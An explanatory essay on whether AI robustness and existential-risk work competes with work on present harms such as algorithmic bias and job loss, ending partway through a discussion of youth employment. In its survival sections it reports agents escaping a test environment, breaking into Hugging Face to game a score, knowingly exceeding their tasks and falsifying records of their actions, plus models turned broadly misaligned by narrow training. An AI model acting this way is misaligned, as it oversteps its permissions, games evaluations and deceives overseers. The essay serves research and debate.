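# AI Robustness and Near-Term Harms Such as Inequality: Must Investment in One Come at the Expense of the Other?

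## What is being weighed against what, and how did the dispute begin?

Research and policy on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deal with two broad kinds of problem. AI systems may fail in unforeseen ways, and if the systems are capable enough, the failures could be catastrophic. Systems in use today also cause harm, often to people who were already badly off. Since about 2016, researchers, executives and journalists have argued over which problem should get priority for money, skilled people and political attention.

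A foundation with one grant left this year might have to choose between two applicants. One team wants to test AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to find out when they fail without warning. The other wants to audit software that employers use to screen job applications, to see whether it rejects qualified people because of their race or sex.

The agent testers work on robustness and predictability. *Robustness* is how well a system keeps working when inputs or conditions differ from those in its training and testing, including when someone tries to make it fail. A driving system that recognises stop signs in sunshine but misses them under snow is not very robust. *Predictability* is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do, especially when it will fail. An agent that fails every task involving dates is more predictable than one that fails fewer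 tasks at random. Many people who fund such work have in mind *existential risk*, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI system that permanently took control of the world would count even if everyone survived.

The auditors work on *near-term harms*, meaning harms from AI systems already in use or about to be, such as discrimination, job loss, surveillance and misinformation. Many of these involve inequality, which can mean three different things. The first is unequal treatment of groups by a system, as when hiring software ranks women below equally qualified men. The second is unequal income and wealth, as when a firm replaces its clerks with software and the savings go to shareholders. The third is unequal gains between countries, as when a country with chip factories and AI laboratories sells services to one that has neither.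 Software that treats every group alike could still increase the other two kinds of inequality.

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use of the same money, time or attention. If the foundation pays for the agent tests, their opportunity cost is whatever good the hiring audit would have done.

### Three positions

The case for putting robustness first rests on the scale and irreversibility of human extinction. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the factual part of the case. Machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world are possible and may arrive soon. Unless developers make sure that these machines' goals fit human welfare, the machines may pursue other goals, and nobody has yet presented a convincing plan for preventing this. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on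 Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the moral part, which is older than the technology, to the principle that all lives count equally. If they do, then future lives count too, and there could be vastly more of them than there are today. On this view, even a small probability of extinction deserves attention. Extinction also cannot be remedied afterward, whereas a society can stop discriminating and at least partly compensate its victims.

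People can hold this view and still care about present harms. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who calls replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination but also says people urgently need to confront those problems.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) make the opposing case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They reason that runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, while existing systems already do concentrated harm, are sure to worsen inequality, and give governments and companies new means of curbing freedom. Society can act on all of these problems today. A negligent or malicious person using AI will probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. Lazar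 and his co-authors add that the gravest dangers of past technologies came from the people who controlled them and used them to gather wealth and power. The executives who warn of extinction are well placed to do the same, and the rules they propose would strengthen their position. The co-authors also argue that a society unwilling to do the hard work of governing existing AI has little reason to trust itself with more advanced systems.

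In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that development had sped up sharply within months, partly because AI systems now help to build their successors, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. He is an interested party, but his account makes it harder to take for granted that runaway AI is "a way off yet", as Lazar and colleagues put it in 2023. Their points about power and practice do not depend on how soon it might arrive.

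A third group would fund both kinds of work because the harms have common causes. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, identify two. The first is that developers do not know how to build systems that reliably behave as intended. One health system meant its algorithm to allocate care by need, but the algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. The second is that competition and weak accountability push organisations to deploy systems before checking them. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with automated risk profiles for efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan argue that with more capable systems, the same two causes could lead to humanity losing control. They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent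 audits, and human oversight of critical decisions. They also want companies to shift spending from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its social effects.

Brauner and Chan make it plausible that some projects serve both goals. It does not follow that the two goals never compete, and the foundation's single grant is a case where they do. Brauner and Chan do not claim otherwise; they concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk. But one foundation's having to choose does not show that a whole society must. Concluding that it must would be the opposite error, the *all-or-nothing framing*, which assumes that effort must go wholly to one class of risk because anything spent on the other is wasted or harmful.

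### Ten years of argument

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. She wrote that warnings about superintelligent machines had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that this "hand-wringing" was a distraction from real problems that might already be deepening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. She added that the people worrying most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men, and that for people who already face marginalisation or bias, "the threats are here."

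That October she and the legal scholar Ryan Calo developed the complaint into a research programme. Their comment in *Nature*, *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), pointed out that hospitals and courts were already using AI although there was no agreed method for assessing its sustained effects on people. They cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. They called for "social-systems analysis", which would follow a system's effects on everyone it touches, from its conception to its regulation, and asked governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in it. They listed thought experiments among the existing responses to AI's social effects, all of which they considered valuable but none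 sufficient, and they did not ask anyone to stop thinking about superintelligence.

One of Crawford and Calo's examples is a model that researchers built to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it advised sending patients with asthma home, although they are at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the model was trained on those records. Someone who tests agents could have used the same example and would call it an unforeseen failure, but Crawford and Calo used it to argue for studying the hospital's guidelines and the insurance rules that shape its records.

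By 2018 Baum had named the two sides "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative future AI. He found that people on each side had different motives. Some futurists care about future generations, while others simply want to build a machine that thinks. Some presentists care about injustice, while others consider speculation about the far future bad science. He therefore proposed dividing people instead into "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want it developed for its own sake. Under this division, Crawford and the philosophers concerned with extinction would both be societalists.

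Baum gave the allies three things to do together:

- make concern for social effects a norm among AI researchers, starting with present issues because those are easier to sell, in the hope that the norm will last until today's distant AI has become tomorrow's product;
- do technical research that applies to any AI system, such as work on preventing unintended harm;
- build policy institutions and expertise that will still be useful when the technology changes.

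He chose these because neither side has to sacrifice anything for them. That makes the proposal attractive, but also of little use to the foundation, whose difficulty is with projects the two sides don't share. Baum acknowledged that societalists would keep disagreeing about which effects matter most, and regarded that as normal politics.

The reconciliation did not hold. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, and criticism from researchers who thought it ignored harms already under way. On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement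 Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The press release also called it crucial to address harms that people already feel, so the center did not adopt the all-or-nothing framing.

Many readers still took it as a ranking. Lazar and colleagues replied the same day. In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objected that talk of all-powerful machines spurs nations to race for them, which benefits technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered that the journal had failed to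 consider the consequences of being wrong. The editorial's objections concern the effects of talking about extinction, while the reply concerns the danger itself, so the objections could be sound even if the danger is real.

The dispute resumed in autumn 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Two days later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to a television interview with Coxon, writing that AI was already causing harm and that constant focus on end-of-the-world scenarios had made matters worse (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). Amodei then published his call to slow down, which the heads of rival companies backed and President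 Trump rejected (GZERO Media, *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*).

*The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, an essay in the left-wing American magazine The Nation, repeats Crawford's complaint with a deadlier example. It cites reporting that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The essay argues that such a tool causes harm by doing what its users intend, so making it more robust would not help the people on the list. Yet it also concedes that the researchers' fears are more than fearmongering, and it calls for nationalising AI companies and creating an international system to prevent proliferation, proposals that few safety researchers would consider complacent.

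Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues against the suspicion that companies talk of extinction to hype their products, win favourable rules or draw attention from present harms. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The survey is good evidence that the concern is sincere, but sincere warnings can displace news coverage of other issues just as cynical ones can. It therefore leaves open the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern for, or action on, present harms.

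### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

Much of this argument has used a vocabulary of time, and the vocabulary is poor. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through published definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" issues and found four dimensions mixed together: what capability an issue requires of AI, when its impact comes, how certain it is and how extreme it is. Some authors switched between dimensions within one definition, identifying near-term issues by when they arise and long-term ones by how advanced the AI would have to be. All four dimensions are matters of degree. A plausible placement of three issues looks like this:

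| Issue | Capability needed | When the impact comes | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring that entrenches inequality between groups | Today's | Now, and possibly for generations | Present harm documented, lasting effect uncertain | Large, perhaps irreversible |
| AI agents that escape a test and break into another company's systems | Today's | Already happened, in July 2026 | Documented | Limited so far |
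| A superhuman system that escapes human control | Far beyond today's | Date disputed | Disputed | Up to extinction |

OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in, escaping a closed test environment and entering the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident is a classic concern of people who want to put robustness first, but it is as near-term as anything the hiring auditors study on every dimension except extremity. Entrenched inequality is a concern of the other camp, but its effects may last much further into the future. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers who divide everything into two categories tend to overlook this combination of present capability and lasting impact. Häggström would drop the word "long-term" altogether, since many experts now expect the decisive advances within years.

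These categories also lead people to misread each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who argued in 2016 against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Their real disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

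The people in this debate, like the issues, do not fall along a single line. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) disputes the usual picture of "AI safety" researchers worried about extinction opposing "AI ethics" researchers worried about social harm. The two groups overlap and disagree internally, and the picture leaves out open-source developers, security professionals and most of the world's population. The names are also misleading, because reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it singles out.

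Some differences remain despite the criticism. Bristow and colleagues find that the safety side tends to prioritize protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics side tends to prioritize those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Someone with the ethics side's priorities could accept every estimate in Hubinger's post and still fund the hiring audit. But in their account, the root disagreement, or one of the main ones, is over a question of fact, namely how likely AI is to slip out of human control. They trace several other disputes to it, including how to divide resources and how far a gain for one cause is a loss for the other.

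## Could unreliable AI threaten humanity's survival?

People disagree widely about whether AI will escape human control, partly because the prediction combines several claims and anyone who doubts one of them can reject it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a leading version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that act on their own, and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to deploy, and that some of the latter will seek power over humans and permanently disempower humanity.

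Carlsmith's argument turns on power. An argument that starts from unreliability has five steps:

1. AI systems behave differently outside the conditions of their training. For this to be dangerous, the world has to present them with situations that developers neither trained nor tested them for, and the change in behaviour has to be large.
2. Some of the resulting failures are failures of aim and not of skill. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In surroundings full of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. It was good at what it did, but it did the wrong thing. This step needs faulty aims to persist in far more capable systems and to conflict seriously with what people want.
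3. Such systems gain autonomy and access to things that matter, such as money, computer networks or weapons. Either people grant the access before they discover the faulty aim, or the systems obtain access that nobody granted.
4. Copies fail together. A company can run one model as thousands of agents, and a fault in the model is then a fault in all of them. The same trigger has to reach many copies at about the same time, and the backups have to share the fault.
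5. The damage cannot be undone. This is the most demanding step, because even a disaster that killed millions would leave survivors who could switch the systems off and rebuild. For an existential catastrophe, nobody can be left who is able to do that.

Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent per step, the result is about 3 percent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that fairly modest disagreements about the steps can produce very different forecasts.

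### Measuring robustness and predictability

To test the first step, researchers need to measure robustness. One measure is a system's performance under the worst conditions it might plausibly meet. Suppose a booking agent completes 98 percent of its tasks on an ordinary day, 95 percent when customers phrase their requests oddly and 60 percent after an airline reorganises its database. Its robustness is 60 percent, although it averages 84 percent across the three conditions. The result depends heavily on who lists the plausible conditions, because the measure leaves out any that they didn't think of.

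One way to measure a system's predictability is *calibration*, which is how well its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. An agent that reports 80 percent confidence on each of a hundred tasks and completes 80 of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users tell which 20 it will fail. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, which is how often an agent reports higher confidence on a task it completes than on one it fails.

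The *Brier score* combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. An agent that completes 70 percent of its tasks and always reports 70 percent confidence gets 0.21. Another agent with the same success rate gets 0.03 if it reports 95 percent confidence on the tasks it completes and 30 percent on the ones it fails.

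### Why copies are a special problem

An AI agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time can still fail at a long job more often than it succeeds. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The agent then has a 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, chance of finishing the job. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is about 90 percent. This calculation ignores that real agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

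Engineers also use independence to make a system safer than its parts. If three inspectors each miss 1 percent of faults, and do so independently, all three will miss the same fault only one time in a million. But three copies of an AI model have the same training and blind spots, so whatever one overlooks, the others will probably overlook too, and in the worst case the three will catch no more faults than one would.

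| Each agent or step fails 1 percent of the time | If errors are independent | If errors are fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| One agent gets through 100 steps | 37 percent of the time | 99 percent of the time |
| Three inspectors all miss the same fault | 1 time in 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100 |
| 1,000 copies face the same situation | About 10 fail each time | All fail 1 time in 100, otherwise none |

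Sharing errors helps the lone agent, because its mistakes all fall on the same few occasions. The thousand copies average 10 failures whether or not they share errors. A company can tolerate 10 failures, because 990 working copies remain to help clean up, but when all thousand fail at once, none remain. The risk of catastrophe therefore depends at least as much on whether failures coincide as on how often they occur.

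Actual copies fall somewhere between the last two columns. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents built on language models often share training data and fail in correlated ways, but they did not measure how strong the correlation is.

Faults can also pass between models. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a *misaligned* model, one that behaves in ways people neither intend nor want, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The training could make that model misaligned as well. A developer who trains new models on the output of older ones might pass on a fault that is invisible in the data.

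### Two years of agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the most direct test of the first step. One of them, Arvind Narayanan, had joined Lazar and Howard in arguing in 2023 that preventing extinction from AI is not an urgent priority. Evidently a person can want reliable agents without accepting the argument about extinction.

The group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They did each task five times, with the models' adjustable randomness turned off where possible. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made software tools fail at random and changed the format of dates and data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer.

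Over those two years the models became steadily more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Most models performed well when tools failed, yet some did much worse when the researchers merely reworded a request. Recent models were better at estimating how often they would succeed. On the general tasks, though, they were no better at predicting which tasks they would get wrong.

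These scores probably overstate the agents' reliability. The group measured robustness as the success rate under a disturbance divided by the normal success rate, so an agent that falls from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.75. It then averaged the scores for three fairly mild kinds of disturbance, which is far from testing the worst plausible case. Agents also reported their confidence only after finishing, so a report of low confidence would come too late if the task was to delete a database.

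One result weakens the fourth step. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another attempt, so copies of a model do not always fail together. The group scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that approves the same refund three times out of five scores 0.04. Agents with higher scores are easier to predict, but if developers raise consistency without removing the underlying faults, copies become more likely to fail on the same occasions.

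In the study, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were minor. The researchers left rule violations out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. But the test was too small to reveal very rare disasters. Even if an agent made all 825 attempts (165 tasks, five times each) without a serious failure, its true rate of serious failure could still be as high as about 1 in 275, assuming the attempts are independent. By comparison, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

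Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks and agents' goals. They point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. Their results support the first step but do not bear on the second.

### When the aim is wrong

Faulty aims are harder to study because nobody can read them directly off a model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that contains a security flaw, and does not mention the flaw. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. They did not expect it to also give alarming answers to harmless questions about other subjects. It claimed that AI should enslave humans,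 praised Nazi ideology and offered dangerous advice.

On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of the answers from a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate rose to about 50 percent with the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers also trained some models on secure code, and others on the same insecure code but with a user openly asking for it, for purposes such as teaching. Neither group misbehaved in a similar way. The researchers suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples seem to express.

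This makes the second step more plausible, because training on one narrow task changed the model's behaviour far outside that task, and the effect was apparently stronger in better models. But it is not evidence of a plan, and Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed". Taking permanent control of the world would require sustained effort, whereas a model that praises Nazis in one answer and gives bad medical advice in the next isn't working towards anything.

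Such misbehaviour may also be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varies considerably from question to question. They predicted some of this variation from a model's internal activity on the same questions before the narrow training. If the method works more generally, developers could look for weak points before training a model further.

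The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, were more persistent. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published reports on the attack on 26 August, but OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the fullest outside account of the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

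OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They still tried to get a passing score, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they went ahead. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

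The first three steps appear in this incident. The agents met a condition nobody had planned for, competently pursued the wrong thing, and obtained access nobody had granted. The incident also complicates the fourth step. The experiments involved several models, and the agents acted together because they could talk to each other, so giving every agent a different model might not have prevented it.

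However, the agents were pursuing a test score. Their activity wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and it is unknown how they would have fared against people determined to stop them. METR's account is also limited, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Tracing the behaviour to its causes would require much deeper access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data.

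### From cheating to taking over

Disempowering humanity is far more extreme than cheating on a test. Carlsmith connects the two through *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue it. Thorstad accepts that power would help many agents get what they want, but argues that it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

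Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns agents that move between possible states of the world and receive a reward in each. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and values each differently. If we reassign those values in every possible way, being switched off is best in only a quarter of the cases. Turner and colleagues proved a far more general version, in which keeping more options open is best under most ways of reassigning the rewards. They conjectured that capable agents would therefore tend to gather resources at others' expense.

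Thorstad responds by imagining 996 additional harmless states, in each of which the agent counts sheep forever. Then 99.6 percent of the reassignments favour counting sheep. If we can use the theorem to predict what real agents will do, developers can easily make them harmless by adding such states. But if a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, we can infer little about its behaviour from the number of states, which also undermines the original result. Thorstad adds that there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that this hardly makes a decent person likely to harm her.

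He also doubts that the faulty aims of simple agents will persist in language models, which understand much about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was superintelligent and its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong.

That answer is weaker evidence than it looks. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad code, it expressed admiration for Nazis. The agents in July also understood that the attack was outside their tasks, but went ahead anyway. An AI can understand what people want without acting on it, so developers have to secure both.

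Thorstad's broader point still holds. In July the agents sought a modest kind of power, access to someone else's computers, as a means to an end. Neither that incident nor the training experiments showed anything close to the pursuit of permanent control. A defender of the five steps could reply that Thorstad demands too much by asking whether a *wide range* of agents would seek such control, since a single model might be enough if a company ran a million copies of it. That is true, but the defender then needs a reason to expect that particular model to seek control, and neither general arguments about power nor the experiments so far provide one.

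### Physical limits and checkpoints

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema magazine essay responding to the extinction statement of May 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that an AI system would have great difficulty getting rid of humanity even if it wanted to. When one species has wiped out another, they write, it has been by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and none of these applies to current AI. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. A superintelligent system would presumably notice this and keep humanity alive.

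To do without people, AI would need automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories. According to the essay, robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and each major step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene. They would have a similar chance with autonomous weapons of mass destruction, which governments would first have to build. The authors concede that an AI system might manipulate people into building things for it, and suggest preparing for this by tackling today's scams and misinformation.

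These are good reasons to think that extinction would not be quick or easy, but they bear less on other kinds of existential catastrophe. A system that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but no reason to leave them in charge. The comparison with plants is not very comforting either, since people cut down forests even though they depend on them. And the claim that AI would protect humanity out of self-interest assumes a system that judges its own interests correctly, while the argument from unreliability concerns systems that misjudge them.

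Checkpoints work only if people notice that they have reached one and are able to stop. They give no protection if everyone continues past them because the systems have worked well so far. In July, OpenAI's isolation of its agents was a kind of checkpoint, and the agents got around it. Richards and colleagues can fairly answer that the attack ended, that investigators examined it and that humanity had plenty of chances to respond. Whether people keep getting such chances depends largely on how much control they have handed over before they discover a fault.

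Richards and colleagues take robustness seriously. They warn that an AI system in control of nuclear weapons could cause disaster by behaving unexpectedly, and that this is more likely with a flawed system than with a superintelligent one. They want research on flawed systems to continue and get more attention. So someone can reject the fifth step and still want much of the work that the other four support.

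### Reliable in whose hands?

A different objection is that AI can be most dangerous when it works. The Nation's essay made this point about the targeting tool Lavender, but it applies more widely. A surveillance system that never fails is worse for dissidents than one that often does. Loyal AI could also help a small group keep power indefinitely, which might make present inequality last.

Experiments support the distinction between an AI system that disobeys and one that obeys too readily. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests, although they misbehaved in other ways. The models trained not to refuse complied, but did not show the same broad misalignment. A developer who fixes one of these faults therefore cannot assume that the other is gone.

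Defenders of robustness can reply that an unreliable weapon is hardly safer, because it may also kill people nobody meant to target. They can add that robustness includes reliably refusing harmful instructions, so a model that helps build a bomb when the request is cleverly worded is not robust.

But greater reliability also changes how people use a system. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but is unacceptable when it works alone. As it becomes more reliable, people will stop checking its work. If an agent fails a tenth as often but its owners give it twenty times as many unsupervised tasks, it will fail twice as many times in total. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that people could use good reliability scores to justify deploying agents too early.

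Reliable refusal mainly protects people from outsiders who try to misuse a company's model. It protects them much less from the company itself, or from a government that controls the model, because whoever can retrain a model can remove its refusals, as Betley and colleagues' comparison models show.

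## How can present AI harms make inequality lasting?

An unfair AI system can be a temporary problem, because its owner can repair it or switch it off. The harm lasts longer if one unfair outcome makes the next more likely. For example, if hiring software wrongly rejects a graduate, the graduate gains no experience and then looks weaker to the next employer, even if that employer is fair. These feedback loops work differently for unequal treatment of groups, unequal income and wealth, and unequal gains between countries, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

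### Unequal treatment leaves a record

The health algorithm that Brauner and Chan cite, which used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, is an old but well-documented case. American health systems used commercial programs of this type to choose patients for extra help, affecting millions of people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white ones. Cost looked like a good stand-in for health by some measures of accuracy, so anyone who checked only those measures would have missed the problem. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

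The finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers later developed a fairer and more accurate version. The error was therefore fixable, but left alone it could have sustained itself. A patient who gets less care this year also costs less this year, and a program that learns from this year's costs will again rank that patient low. This loop has some limit, because untreated illness may end in an expensive emergency that raises the recorded cost.

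Hiring software lacks even that limited correction. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) describe an Amazon hiring algorithm that downgraded women, and explain that a model will do this if it learns from records in which employers mostly hired men. An employer can see how well its recruits work but not how well rejected applicants would have worked, so it collects no data that would reveal when the software has turned away good applicants.

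A simple calculation shows how large the effect of such a loop can be. Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, have equal amounts of crime, but the police start with 60 recorded offences in Northside and 40 in Southside, perhaps because the police station is in Northside. The police send out 100 patrols a year, and each records one new offence wherever it goes.

If the police divide their patrols in proportion to all past records, 60 patrols go to Northside and find 60 offences, and 40 go to Southside and find 40. The totals are now 120 and 80, so next year's patrols split the same way. In practice, chance would shift Northside's share slightly, but nothing pulls it back towards 50 percent. The police could repeat this for decades, and each year's figures would seem to confirm the last.

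Now suppose they send every patrol to the district with more records. After one year the totals are 160 and 40, and after two years 260 and 40. The gap in recorded offences grows by 100 a year without limit, although the two districts are equally safe.

| How the police allocate patrols | Northside's share of all records at the start | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 60% | 60% | 60% |
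| All to the district with more records | 60% | 80% | 93% |
| In proportion, but residents report half of all new offences | 60% | 57.5% | 54.5% |

In the last row, patrols find only 50 of the year's 100 new offences, and residents report the other 50. Because crime is equal in the two districts, 25 of those reports come from each. These outside reports slowly correct the record. How long a biased pattern lasts therefore depends heavily on how much of a system's data comes from its own past decisions.

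An analyst could also discover the error more easily under the proportional rule. She could divide offences by patrols, get one offence per patrol in both districts, and conclude that crime is equal. If no patrol ever goes to Southside, she has no data from there to compare. The example leaves out a lot, including the possibility that patrols deter crime, but the same problem arises when hiring software rejects every applicant of a certain type, because the employer gets no data on how those applicants would have performed.

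### The first job

AI could make income inequality lasting if it closes off the jobs in which people start their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They divide occupations into fifths by how many of the tasks a language model could help with or take over.

They find no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the more exposed group is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other group. Older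 workers show no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs rather than by firing people, and base pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and young people's employment did not fall in the same way where people mostly use it to help with a task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, not as proof that AI is the cause.

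*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) proposes remote work as a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do remotely. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both counts, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. Beginners are harder to supervise over video and learn less from colleagues, so a firm with remote staff has reason to prefer experienced people. Analysed separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a similar fall in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler analysed them together, remote work kept its effect and AI exposure lost most of its own.

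| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Lambert and Schindler |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Payrolls of American firms | 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia |
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2017 to 2025 |
| Main outcome | Number of 22- to 25-year-olds in work | Share of new hires and advertisements for people with little experience |
| Result for AI before accounting for remote work | Employment in the most exposed fifth falls 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed | Junior share of new hires falls about 5 percentage points (high against low exposure) |
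| After accounting for remote work | 15 percentage points | Much smaller, often indistinguishable from zero |

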